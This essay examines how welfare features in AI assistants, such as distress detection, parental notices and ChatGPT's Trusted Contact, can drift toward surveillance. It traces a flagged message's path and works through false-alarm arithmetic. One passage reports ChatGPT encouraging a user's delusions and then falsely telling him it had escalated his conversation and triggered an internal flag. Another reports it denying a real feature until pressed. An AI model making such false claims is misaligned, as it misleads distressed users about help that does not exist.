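# When welfare features in AI assistants become surveillance tools

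## What welfare features are and how their purpose changes

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A welfare feature is a function whose stated purpose is to protect the person it observes. Many assistants have welfare features, and so do the monitoring products that schools, employers and care providers put on devices and accounts. There are three main kinds of welfare feature.

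- A wellbeing check is a prompt that asks how a user is doing or suggests a break. After two hours of conversation late at night, for example, a message appears asking whether the user would like to stop for a while.
- Distress detection is automated inference, from words or behaviour, that a person may be in emotional trouble or at risk of self-harm. A student revising for an exam types that nobody would notice if she were gone, and the software scores the sentence as a possible sign of suicidal thinking.
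- Safety monitoring is automated scanning for danger to the user or to others, often followed by human review. A user describes a plan to hurt a former colleague, the software puts the conversation in a queue, and an employee reads it.

A wellbeing check can work without leaving any record, but distress detection and safety monitoring normally produce a flag, the system's internal mark that a message or account may show risk. A flag may lead to an alert, a notice to someone outside the conversation. Anyone who receives the alert or can see the flagged material is a recipient, such as a parent, counsellor, manager or police officer. Two organisations decide who the recipients are. The operator runs the assistant or monitoring product, and the deploying institution (the school, employer or care provider) provides it to users. Either can change what a flag leads to without changing the detection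 software, sometimes just by entering a new email address in the settings.

### Function creep

Scholars call this gradual change function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had yet written a paper about the concept. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

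The proper activity of a system is what it is for, which is narrower than what it can do. Software that picks out despairing messages could probably pick out resentful ones too, but finding resentful employees is not its proper activity. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing the system does. Koops argues that function creep looks linear, like a little more of the same, but is not. Sending alerts to a third counsellor extends what the system already does, but sending them to the person who decides on expulsions is transformative, even though the settings page looks almost identical.

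Koops observes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth. People miss such changes partly for legal reasons. According to the law review article *Privacy Nicks* (2024), lawmakers, regulators and judges mostly ask only whether a harm has crossed a threshold. A feeling that a technology is creepy does not cross it, and neither does a step that merely makes later privacy problems more likely, so small steps are allowed one at a time.

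Citing precedent also hides the change. Markus Naarttijärvi, who studied Swedish surveillance law from 1945 to 2013, describes in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) how legislators cited earlier reforms as proof that each new one was nothing new. They also kept reusing, almost word for word, an old judgement that records about communications are much less sensitive than their content, although those records were numbers dialled from a landline in the 1960s and can now include a phone's location minute by minute.

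The remaining term, "contestable", distinguishes function creep from innovation, since new functions are often welcome. According to Koops's preprint of *The Concept of Function Creep*, creep is a problem partly because of the change itself and partly because the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative", so nobody holds the discussion it needs. The same new function could therefore be innovation in one institution and creep in another, depending on whether anyone announced it and gave others a chance to object. Calling a change function creep is a way to demand that discussion, but it doesn't settle how the discussion should end.

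Arif Kornweitz finds this picture too reassuring in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the lexicon of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. He argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. A system that controls who enters company grounds can also track attendance or check for face masks. He says reuse is the "modus operandi" of such systems, and calling it an exception implies more control than designers have. He adds that powerful parties decide what counts as a system's purpose, so anyone who measures deviation from that purpose starts from their view. For the same reasons, he doubts that purpose limitation, the legal principle that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, can achieve much when engineers merely write it into the software.

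This argument is persuasive as a forecast but less so as a reason to drop the concept. Kornweitz gives cases but no rates, so readers can't learn from his essay how often reuse happens. Even if all reuse is normal, somebody still has to separate the reuse that helps the people observed from the reuse that hurts them. He describes a helpful case himself, in which researchers repurposed a medical risk-scoring system to show that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients. A buyer can still start from his claim and assume that any detector or store of flags could be used for another purpose, and the operator should have to show what prevents that.

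### Care, control and the setting where someone spoke

Protecting people and managing them often require the same monitoring. The sociologist David Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details for "influence, management, protection or direction". Lyon (1994), in *The Electronic Eye*, had described surveillance as having two faces. A government can track a person by Social Insurance Number and use the same computer system to make sure that the person receives unemployment benefits.

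By this definition, a welfare feature is a protective form of surveillance from the start. Some scholars object to this neutral usage and would reserve the word for watching that harms or dominates. In everyday speech, too, a "surveillance tool" usually means a tool for control. The dispute changes little for someone auditing a product, because the detector's output looks the same whether it is used to protect people or to control them, and the two uses differ in who reads the output and what they do next.

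Features may shift from care to control more often than the reverse. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* reports an observation from technology studies that function creep often runs from a context of care to one of control. It also gives the mild example of the driver's licence, which began as a road-safety measure and became a general form of identification.

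Maxim Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, goes further and argues that the concept of function creep, in which a system starts doing more than its designers intended, misses an important kind of drift. A system can also shift from supporting people to controlling them while its official purpose stays the same. His indicator of this shift is who bears the consequences of a false positive, a case where the system wrongly singles someone out. In Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme, the state bears them. In Michigan's MiDAS, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims, the claimants did, and tens of thousands of them were falsely accused. MiDAS was switched on by a single administrative decision, which took nine years and a $20 million settlement to reverse.

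Dedyaev argues that the drift happens because officials can count the results of control (money saved, violations found) within a budget cycle, while a crisis that never happened is hard to report. This seems likely to apply to a distress detector too. His evidence is narrower than his thesis, though. He chose six cases to trace a mechanism and does not present them as representative. MiDAS was a fraud detector from the start, so it is better evidence of what it takes to reverse such a system than of care turning into control.

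Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a standard for when watching is acceptable: people should gather and pass on information according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) breaks those norms into three parameters: the actors (the person the information is about, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "as required by law". If a student tells a counsellor in confidence about her panic attacks and the counsellor forwards her words to the admissions office, the counsellor has broken the norm even though the information is the same.

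A new flow of information that breaks a norm is suspect, but not necessarily wrong. To judge it, Nissenbaum compares how well the new and old flows serve first the interests of the people affected, then wider values such as fairness and liberty, and finally the aims of the setting. In her medical example, access to health records is so lax that people avoid diagnosis and treatment, which harms them and others and also defeats the purpose of health care. Distress detection would fail in the same way if it made people stop confiding in the assistant.

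She also points out that rules holding companies to their stated purposes have a weakness, because the companies write those purposes themselves. A university that says it collects messages "to support student success" can still use them in almost any way.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis (2025) predicts that contextual integrity would favor corporations if courts adopted it, because judges would have to balance an open-ended list of values and each side would describe the setting to suit itself. Most relevant here, he worries that a data practice that survives a legal challenge can become ingrained, and that the norm changes as people get used to it. His prediction is about courts, but the same thing can happen inside an institution where managers have been reading alerts for years. The obvious precaution is to compare an information flow with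 the norms in force when people first gave the information, rather than with current habits.

### The five changes

A welfare feature's stated purpose can be vague from the start, or can stay the same while practice changes, so it makes sense to look at how the feature is used as well. That use can shift in five ways. Suppose a university gives its students a study assistant that detects distress. The university notifies students that alerts go to the counselling service so that counsellors can offer help to anyone at risk of self-harm. In her first term, Dana writes that she does not want to wake up tomorrow. The assistant flags the message, a counsellor phones her, and she accepts an appointment. Over the next two years, the following happens.

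- A new recipient: the counselling service closes for the winter holiday, so an administrator copies alerts to the residence office, which also handles complaints about noise and drugs. Dana's next alert arrives there, and the copying continues after the holiday.
- A new target, meaning a change in what the system looks for: the residence office asks the operator to add mentions of drugs, since drug use is a health risk. Dana's joke about a party now produces a flag.
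- A new consequence: a flag used to lead to an offer of help. Now three flags in a term lead to a formal review of whether a student is fit to continue, and Dana has three.
- A new person watched: the university extends the assistant to teaching staff and leaves detection switched on. Dana's tutor, who never saw the notice to students, writes about exhaustion and gets a flag too.
- A new holder of the data: the operator sells its education business, and two years of flags pass to a company that also sells screening services to employers.

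Each step had a plausible reason. Only the new target changed what the software detects. The new consequence is the easiest change to overlook, because the same recipient can get the same alert on apparently the same terms but use it differently. An audit that only maps where data goes would not find this change.

### Telling documented reuse from possible reuse

Dana's university is invented, so it shows only what could happen. A real case counts as evidence of reuse when the record includes the purpose first stated, the later use, and proof that the later use took place. Without that proof, the case shows only that reuse is possible.

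Denmark's police DNA database is a good example of how a system's purpose can change, though it was never a welfare feature. Ask Risom Bøge and Peter Lauritsen reconstruct its history in *Reassembling surveillance creep* (2017). The database opened in 2000 for a limited set of serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate, and the law did not let police register people charged with it. That autumn the police on the island of Bornholm, facing a wave of burglaries, noticed that the law did let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could also extract DNA from cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles. They stored profiles from the burglaries and compared them with samples from people they had charged. One man matched four of the profiles and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and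 theft. Other districts copied the method, and by 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined.

Much of the literature on creep does not reach this standard. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on the COVID-19 pandemic, found that 30 authors warned of creep, but it described the discussion as largely speculative. Many of the 30 based their warnings on what governments had done after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings*, a patient representative feared that cameras for overnight checks in some rooms would end up "in every room". The fear is reasonable from someone who knows the wards, but the representative did not report that the cameras had spread.

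Data can cause harm even when its reuse is only a possibility. Kornweitz describes how the World Food Programme, which held biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with the data-analysis firm Palantir. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the government would punish them as suspected suppliers of data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the workers' fear still counts as a documented effect of possible reuse.

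Some expansions are open decisions. The Danish case ended with one in 2005, when parliament voted to let police register burglars and most other people charged with imprisonable offences. American prescription databases, another example, began as tools for prescribers. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes how state laws then explicitly gave police access, and calls this function creep. The label fits poorly under Koops's definition because a statute is hardly imperceptible, although a patient collecting a prescription may never have heard of it.

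A public vote is not enough, however, if lawmakers don't acknowledge what they are changing. Naarttijärvi describes two surveillance laws that the Swedish parliament passed. When legislators allowed preventive phone tapping in the early 1970s, they said plainly that it departed from established safeguards, and they limited it to foreigners already facing deportation as suspected members of terrorist organisations, usually no more than three people a year. In 2007 the government extended preventive surveillance well beyond that group, but argued that this was no significant departure because the earlier law existed.

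Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is to assess a system regularly, discuss possible creep, and make those responsible argue why a change fits the system's purpose. In practice, an openly decided expansion should leave a document, written before the new use began, that describes it as a change and justifies it by the original purpose rather than the most recent step. The people observed should have been told about the change, and someone should have had the power to refuse it. Dana's university could have met these conditions when it first copied alerts to the residence office. It would have had to tell students that staff who handle complaints about them would now read the alerts, and some students would have objected.

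## Tracing what happens to a flagged message

To notice any of the five changes, someone needs a record of how the feature worked before. A data path is a good way to keep one. It is a table or drawing that shows what happens to a message from the moment a user types it to the last action anyone takes in response. Whoever makes it answers five questions at each stage.

- What does the software or the person at this stage read: one sentence, a whole conversation, or months of chats?
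- What do they infer from it?
- What do they store?
- Who can see the result?
- What may those people do next?

Only the answer to the last question would have recorded the new consequence in Dana's case, yet that question is easy to skip because it isn't about data.

Each answer needs a date and a source, such as the operator's website, a contract or a test. If nobody knows the answer, the cell should stay empty and become a question for the operator.

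An assistant's own answers are not evidence of what happens to a flagged message. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read more than a million words from the case of Allan Brooks, a man whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report this, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) counts both claims among ChatGPT's false promises.

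### From message to flag

ChatGPT is a good example because OpenAI has described in some detail how it handles flagged messages, and has changed the process several times since August 2025. The two users here are invented. Ines is 16 and has linked her account to her father's. Tom is 43 and has named his sister as the person ChatGPT may contact. One evening, each of them types that everyone would be better off without them.

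Software analyses the message first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers (programs trained to sort material into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

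The system may read more than the flagged sentence. OpenAI points out that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. What Tom wrote in March may affect how the software interprets what he writes in October. The first cell of the table should therefore include earlier messages and conversations as well as the flagged message.

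The software also infers the user's age. In the 2025 document, OpenAI described a system that would predict whether a user is under 18 and default to the teenage version when unsure. An adult mistaken for a minor can verify their age. The age prediction decides which protections apply, and an error in it affects even people who have shown no sign of distress.

Some consequences follow before any human is involved. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to other models. ChatGPT also shows crisis helplines and encourages users to contact people they trust. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. A novelist who drafted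 a violent scene might therefore get vaguer answers to a chemistry question a week later. OpenAI is also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, whatever their chats contain.

### Who reads the flagged conversation

Trained staff then assess what the software has flagged. According to OpenAI's April account, they look at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time. Reviewers can therefore see much more than the flagged sentence. OpenAI says it limits their access to user information, has them work within secure systems and requires them to keep the information confidential.

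The reviewers can dismiss a flag, lower its priority, find a violation of OpenAI's rules, or escalate the case for a more detailed investigation, which may end in a report to the police. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

OpenAI describes the people who do this work as a "small team." Futurism's Noor Al-Sibai quoted the phrase from a passage on threats to others in a long OpenAI post from August 2025, which was mainly about mental health harms. OpenAI used it again in 2026 for the reviewers of self-harm cases. Neither announcement gives a headcount. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* gives a bleaker description of a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up. One reviewer, whom the story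 calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

A backlog is plausible at this scale. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people a week, if ChatGPT has 900 million users. If each of them produced one conversation for review, about 8,000 would arrive every hour, day and night. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 670 people on shift at all times.

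The queue for welfare notices is presumably much shorter, since a notice needs someone to receive it. If one in a hundred of these users had a trusted contact or a linked parent, seven reviewers on shift would be enough. Both the five minutes and the one in a hundred are guesses, chosen to show how the workload scales. Staffing that works while few people use a feature can fail once the operator promotes it. Managers then have to hire, send notices late, raise the threshold for review, or stop having a person read every case. Only hiring keeps the feature as the operator described it, so an auditor should ask how many reviewers are on shift and how old the oldest unread flag is.

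### Notices to parents

Ines's father may then receive a notice, because his account is linked to hers. Either of them could have requested the link, and the other had to accept. Safety notifications are on by default for linked accounts, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Linking doesn't let her father read her conversations. The notice briefly describes the type of concern and lists some sources of support. It doesn't include a transcript, and OpenAI's support staff cannot give him one. Ines can unlink the accounts at any time, but ChatGPT then notifies her father.

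What can set off a notice has grown in about a year from one kind of concern to three.

In September 2025, OpenAI's notices to parents covered only self-harm. *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, explains that a small team reviews each case and that OpenAI contacts parents if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and preferred that to staying silent.

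On 13 July 2026 OpenAI added to the same announcement that it would now also notify parents when it bans their linked teenager over violent activity. It does not intend the notices to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026) describes an example in which the parent first receives notice of an "important update" about the account, then a longer message explaining that OpenAI has deactivated it under its rules on acts of violence. Moonshot, a firm that monitors and counters online violence, helped to develop the feature. OpenAI had promised stronger safety measures after news emerged that it had banned the account of the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without telling the authorities.

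By late October 2026 the help page also listed behaviours that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, had listed only self-harm and violence bans. The new wording seems broader than the wording for self-harm, which requires reviewers to identify a "serious" concern. It applies only to ordinary chats, not to ChatGPT Work or Codex, two other parts of the product.

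The three kinds of notice don't have the same safeguards. OpenAI states that specially trained reviewers evaluate concerns about self-harm and eating before it sends anything. For bans, it says only that review processes "may differ". OpenAI says elsewhere that people assess flagged accounts, so a human probably does look at most of these cases, but a parent can't tell from the help page whether anyone looked at theirs. A father who learns from a ban notice that his daughter broke a rule about violence may take it as a verdict and not as a reason to check on her.

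The notices may not always arrive. In a test by the children's media group Common Sense Media, 450 prompts produced two parental alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings.

### Trusted Contact

Tom's path ends with a person he chose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the launch post of 7 May, describes the process. An adult names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first. Reviewers then assess the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message.

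So Tom's sister would learn that he had discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and that OpenAI was notifying her so she could reach out. She would not see what he wrote. The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation.

This design is better than the parental notice in at least two ways. Tom chose the recipient while he was well, and he gets a warning before his sister is notified. OpenAI describes no such warning for Ines on its parental controls page.

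On its Trusted Contact page, OpenAI writes that if users don't receive the warning, nobody will send their conversation for human review. That promise seems to cover only the review that leads to a Trusted Contact notice. In its April post, OpenAI describes human review of flagged accounts and conversations in general, and mentions no advance warning. So even if Tom gets no warning, someone may have read his chats.

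Tom's sister doesn't need a ChatGPT account, but OpenAI holds her name and contact details, and a record of how she answered the invitation. It may share this information with affiliates, with service providers, and with authorities or other third parties where the law requires it or where necessary to protect "rights, safety, and security". If she wants to stop after accepting, OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says her removal may take up to a week. Tom can also remove her in his settings.

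OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to respond to a notice by checking in calmly, asking directly about suicide if she is worried, and calling the emergency services if he is in immediate danger. If she can't reach him, she might contact another trusted person who can. This is sensible advice, but it means somebody Tom never chose may hear that he has talked about suicide.

All of this depends on Tom having found the feature. In September 2026, the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how users learn about it for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). ChatGPT had never mentioned Trusted Contact to her, her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then set up an account, and the app didn't mention the feature. When Chatterjee asked about it, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of another app,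 and acknowledged the feature only after she insisted. Trusted Contact was not available in voice conversations. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress, and reported good adoption but gave no figures.

NPR asked only a handful of people, so its test can't show how many users know about the feature, only that a new user can finish signing up without hearing of it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally everybody would be offered it before an emergency. People in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues had also wanted to set up a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot's prompt would persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal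 thoughts, because such people often believe they are a burden on others. If an adult has no contact set up, ChatGPT can suggest a helpline or a friend but has nobody to notify.

Institutions also have reason to check because OpenAI offers Trusted Contact only on personal accounts, not in the shared workspaces it sells to businesses and universities. If Dana's university had bought ChatGPT Edu, she could not have named a contact there. The university would have had to ask OpenAI separately what detection and review still applied to her messages.

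### The finished path

In late 2026, a flagged ChatGPT message takes the following path. "Not stated" means that OpenAI's description of that stage does not give the answer.

| Stage | Material read | Inference or decision | Record left | Who sees the result, and what they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Messages, other content and behaviour, sometimes across chats | Possible self-harm, disordered eating or violence; likely age | A flag; its contents are not stated | Software can switch models, restrict answers, show helplines or send the case to review |
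| Human review | The flagged exchange, the conversation around it, behaviour over time | A serious concern, a broken rule, or neither | Not stated | Reviewers can dismiss, escalate, ban or approve a notice |
| Notice to a parent | A brief description of the concern or the ban | The parent's own interpretation | A message on the parent's phone or in their email | The parent can talk to the teenager, find help, change settings or punish |
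| Notice to a trusted contact | The user's name and the general reason | The contact's own interpretation | A message to the contact; OpenAI's record of the contact's details | The contact can check in, call for help or tell someone else |

The records column has the least information, and it matters most for later reuse. The table also lacks counts of how many conversations the software flags, how many of those the reviewers dismiss, and how many notices go out. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A buyer could ask now whether it will include these counts.

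All five changes could occur on this path without OpenAI collecting anything new. Some already have, mostly in the open.

- A new recipient can appear wherever someone sends a notice. OpenAI was reviewing threats and banning users by August 2025, and in July 2026 it began telling parents about the bans. Emergency services are another possible recipient. In August 2025 OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, as heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* noted. By the end of September it was working out when to call them or other emergency services about a teenager whose parents it couldn't reach.
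- A new target can enter at detection or at review. Disordered eating is the documented case. The reviewers' instructions are the harder place to check, because a manager can widen them in an afternoon and leave the software exactly as it was.
- A new consequence can start in the software, as it will when warning signs in recent chats make ChatGPT's answers more restrictive. It can also start at home. If Ines's father responds to a notice by taking her phone away, no log at OpenAI will show it.
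- A new person comes under observation when the operator extends a feature or adjusts an inference. Trusted Contact took alerts from teenagers to adults, though only adults who ask for them. Age prediction could do something similar with no one's agreement: if OpenAI demanded more certainty before treating a user as an adult, more adults would get the teenage restrictions.
- A new holder could receive flags through a service provider, an affiliate or a sale. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Contact already allow it to share contacts' details with the first two. A sale of flags is only a possibility.

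By default, a setting on a linked teenager's account lets OpenAI use the conversations to improve its models. This use fits none of the five well. OpenAI does not say on the parental controls page whether it excludes flagged conversations, so Ines's father might want to switch the setting off.

The July change does fairly well on the test of open acknowledgement. OpenAI dated it, attached it to the original announcement and listed what it should not cover. The addition of disordered eating is harder to judge. A family that linked accounts in September 2025 agreed to notices about self-harm, so the judgment depends on whether OpenAI told that family about the later triggers or left them to find out from a help page.

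### Drawing the path for another assistant

A buyer considering Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI or a chatbot made for schools should make a separate table for each, because they may not handle flagged messages the way ChatGPT does. The unclear parts of OpenAI's account suggest what to ask about the others.

- Does a person read the conversation before every kind of alert, or only before some?
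- Does the user get a warning before a person reads it, or only before an alert goes out?
- Which versions of the product have the feature, and does detection still run in the versions that don't?
- What happens if the recipient doesn't respond?
- How many flags, reviews and alerts were there in the last three months, and how many reviewers were on shift?
- Will the operator tell customers before it changes any of these answers?

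The operator of a school chatbot can supply only part of this information, because the school usually chooses who gets the alerts and what those people do next. The table therefore needs the school's actual settings and a named member of staff for each recipient. Listing a shared inbox doesn't show who sees the message, since access to the inbox can change without any change to the chatbot.

Whoever fills in the table should also save a dated copy of every page they relied on. OpenAI's help pages show roughly how long ago someone updated them, but not what changed. A parent who read the current list of triggers in November 2026 could not tell from it that disordered eating had been added recently.

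## Measuring false alarms, missed cases and lost trust

Even a complete data path doesn't show how often the software is right. A distress detector can flag someone who is in no danger (a false alarm) or overlook someone who is (a missed case). Both depend on how alarming a message must be before the software flags it, so the operator can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. People who know about the detector may also stop writing about how they feel, a harm that counting false alarms and missed cases doesn't capture.

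### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all people observed who have the condition. A parent or counsellor who receives an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

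Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users a week. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be 1,500 people here. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 1,350 of them. At 99% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags would be correct.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
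|---|---|---|
| People at risk, flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People at risk, missed | 150 | 150 |
| People not at risk, flagged | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Positive predictive value | about 12% | about 57% |

In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

When the condition is rare, the last term is large, and specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Rarity also means that a seller's claim that a detector is "99% accurate" means very little, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of these users.

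The result also depends on who is being observed. If Dana's university has 20,000 students and the same base rate, the detector produces 27 true flags and about 200 false ones a week. But students may confide less in a study assistant than in ChatGPT. If the base rate were a tenth as high, there would be about three true flags and still about 200 false ones, so only about one alert in a hundred would be right. A positive predictive value measured on one product therefore may not hold for another.

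False alarms also accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of people each week, and each week is independent of the last, about a third of people will be wrongly flagged at least once in 40 weeks (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%). If it wrongly flags 0.1% each week, about 4% will be.

In practice, a student's false alarms aren't independent from week to week. A student writing a novel about grief will set off the detector repeatedly, while most of her classmates never do. Fewer people are wrongly flagged than if the weeks were independent, but each of them collects many flags. That is particularly bad where an institution counts flags, as Dana's university did when it decided that three in a term would trigger a formal review.

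Even a correct flag means only that the conversation contained signs of suicidal planning. Predicting who will go on to attempt suicide is much harder. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed statistical models built mostly on health records. Most of the models classified people well overall, but when they predicted a death by suicide, they were right 1% of the time or less. A recipient should treat an alert as a reason to ask how the person is, and an institution that treats it as a finding about the person will usually be mistaken.

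### What human review can repair

Human review works as a second test for the people flagged by the first. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the false flags and keep 95% of the true ones, about 1,283 true flags and 499 false ones remain, and the positive predictive value rises from 12% to 72%. This is a good reason to insist that a person read every case before an alert goes out.

The reviewers would also dismiss about 68 people who were at risk, and they could not help the 150 whom the software never flagged. They would read the conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were in no danger. At five minutes per flag, the work would take 945 hours a week, enough for about 24 full-time reviewers. The earlier figure of 670 reviewers on shift for ChatGPT assumed software that made no mistakes. With this detector, ChatGPT would need about 5,000 on shift.

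The 95% figure is probably too high. Reviewers read the same words as the software, so a piece of fiction pasted in without explanation can mislead both. A reviewer who dismisses seven of every eight flags may also start to expect the next one to be false. Reviewers who never find out what happened to a user can't learn from their mistakes. An auditor can check some of this by slipping cases with known answers into the queue and by having two reviewers judge the same cases independently.

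### What detectors miss

Software recognises explicit statements much better than indirect ones. Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes pilot studies in which language models did well when a user stated an intention to die but were inconsistent when the wish was vague or passive. One tester wrote of wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

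Hanson knows of no highly accurate or universally validated method that works at scale outside clinical settings, although several American states now require chatbot operators to use "evidence-based methods". Researchers also disagree about which signals best predict risk.

OpenAI's 0.15% counts explicit indicators, so people who write indirectly may be missing from the base rate as well as from the flags. Suppose another 1,500 people in the worked case write indirectly and the detector catches 40% of them. It then finds 1,950 of 3,000 people, a sensitivity of 65%, although an evaluation that used only explicit messages would still give 90%. A buyer should ask for sensitivity on indirect messages separately, and in each language users write in.

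*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, has more recent figures for one product. The institute tested the version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that OpenAI announced in August 2026, and ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service.

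ChatGPT offered such a resource for 77% of the 201 prompts before the launch and 74% after. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the figure was 88% both times. That is close to the 90% in the worked case, but it measures the chatbot's replies, not what the software behind it flagged. The share of replies to depression prompts that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. However, the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and the clinicians judged much of the advice sound.

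The same test found false alarms. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, an attention disorder, though the experts thought none of them needed one. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that teenagers who keep getting needless referrals may stop reading them.

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI disputed the study's findings, saying that larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the study period. The study and OpenAI could both be right, because the total would rise if ChatGPT showed more hotlines to teenagers who didn't need them. The total doesn't show how many teenagers who needed a hotline were given one.

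The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused the differences. It tested only from the San Francisco area, left out voice conversations, and didn't calculate how closely its raters agreed.

### Two tests of parental alerts

A chatbot can recommend a hotline without alerting anyone, so the alerts need separate testing. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested them on more than a dozen new, free accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers posed as four invented teenagers in a crisis involving suicide, self-harm, restricted eating or purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

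The institute's longer tests produced only four alerts. Before the launch, testers ran 990 prompts over several weeks on one linked account for a 13-year-old, and the psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts came, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers ran 450 prompts on another such account, of which 251 warranted a resource. Two alerts came within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither of these gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the testing continued.

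The widely reported figure of two alerts in 450 prompts is less alarming than it sounds, because all 450 came from one account and a parent doesn't need 251 alerts about one child. The psychiatrists also judged which prompts deserved a crisis resource, a lower bar than OpenAI's standard for contacting a parent. The new accounts that triggered no alerts are more worrying, because nearly every new account should have triggered at least one.

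OpenAI's main objection, which it gave to the Associated Press, is that most of the testing on those accounts may have finished before the parental controls were active, and that the findings were therefore inaccurate (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). It told Tech Times UK that linking can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. It said it had committed to notifying parents within an hour after linking.

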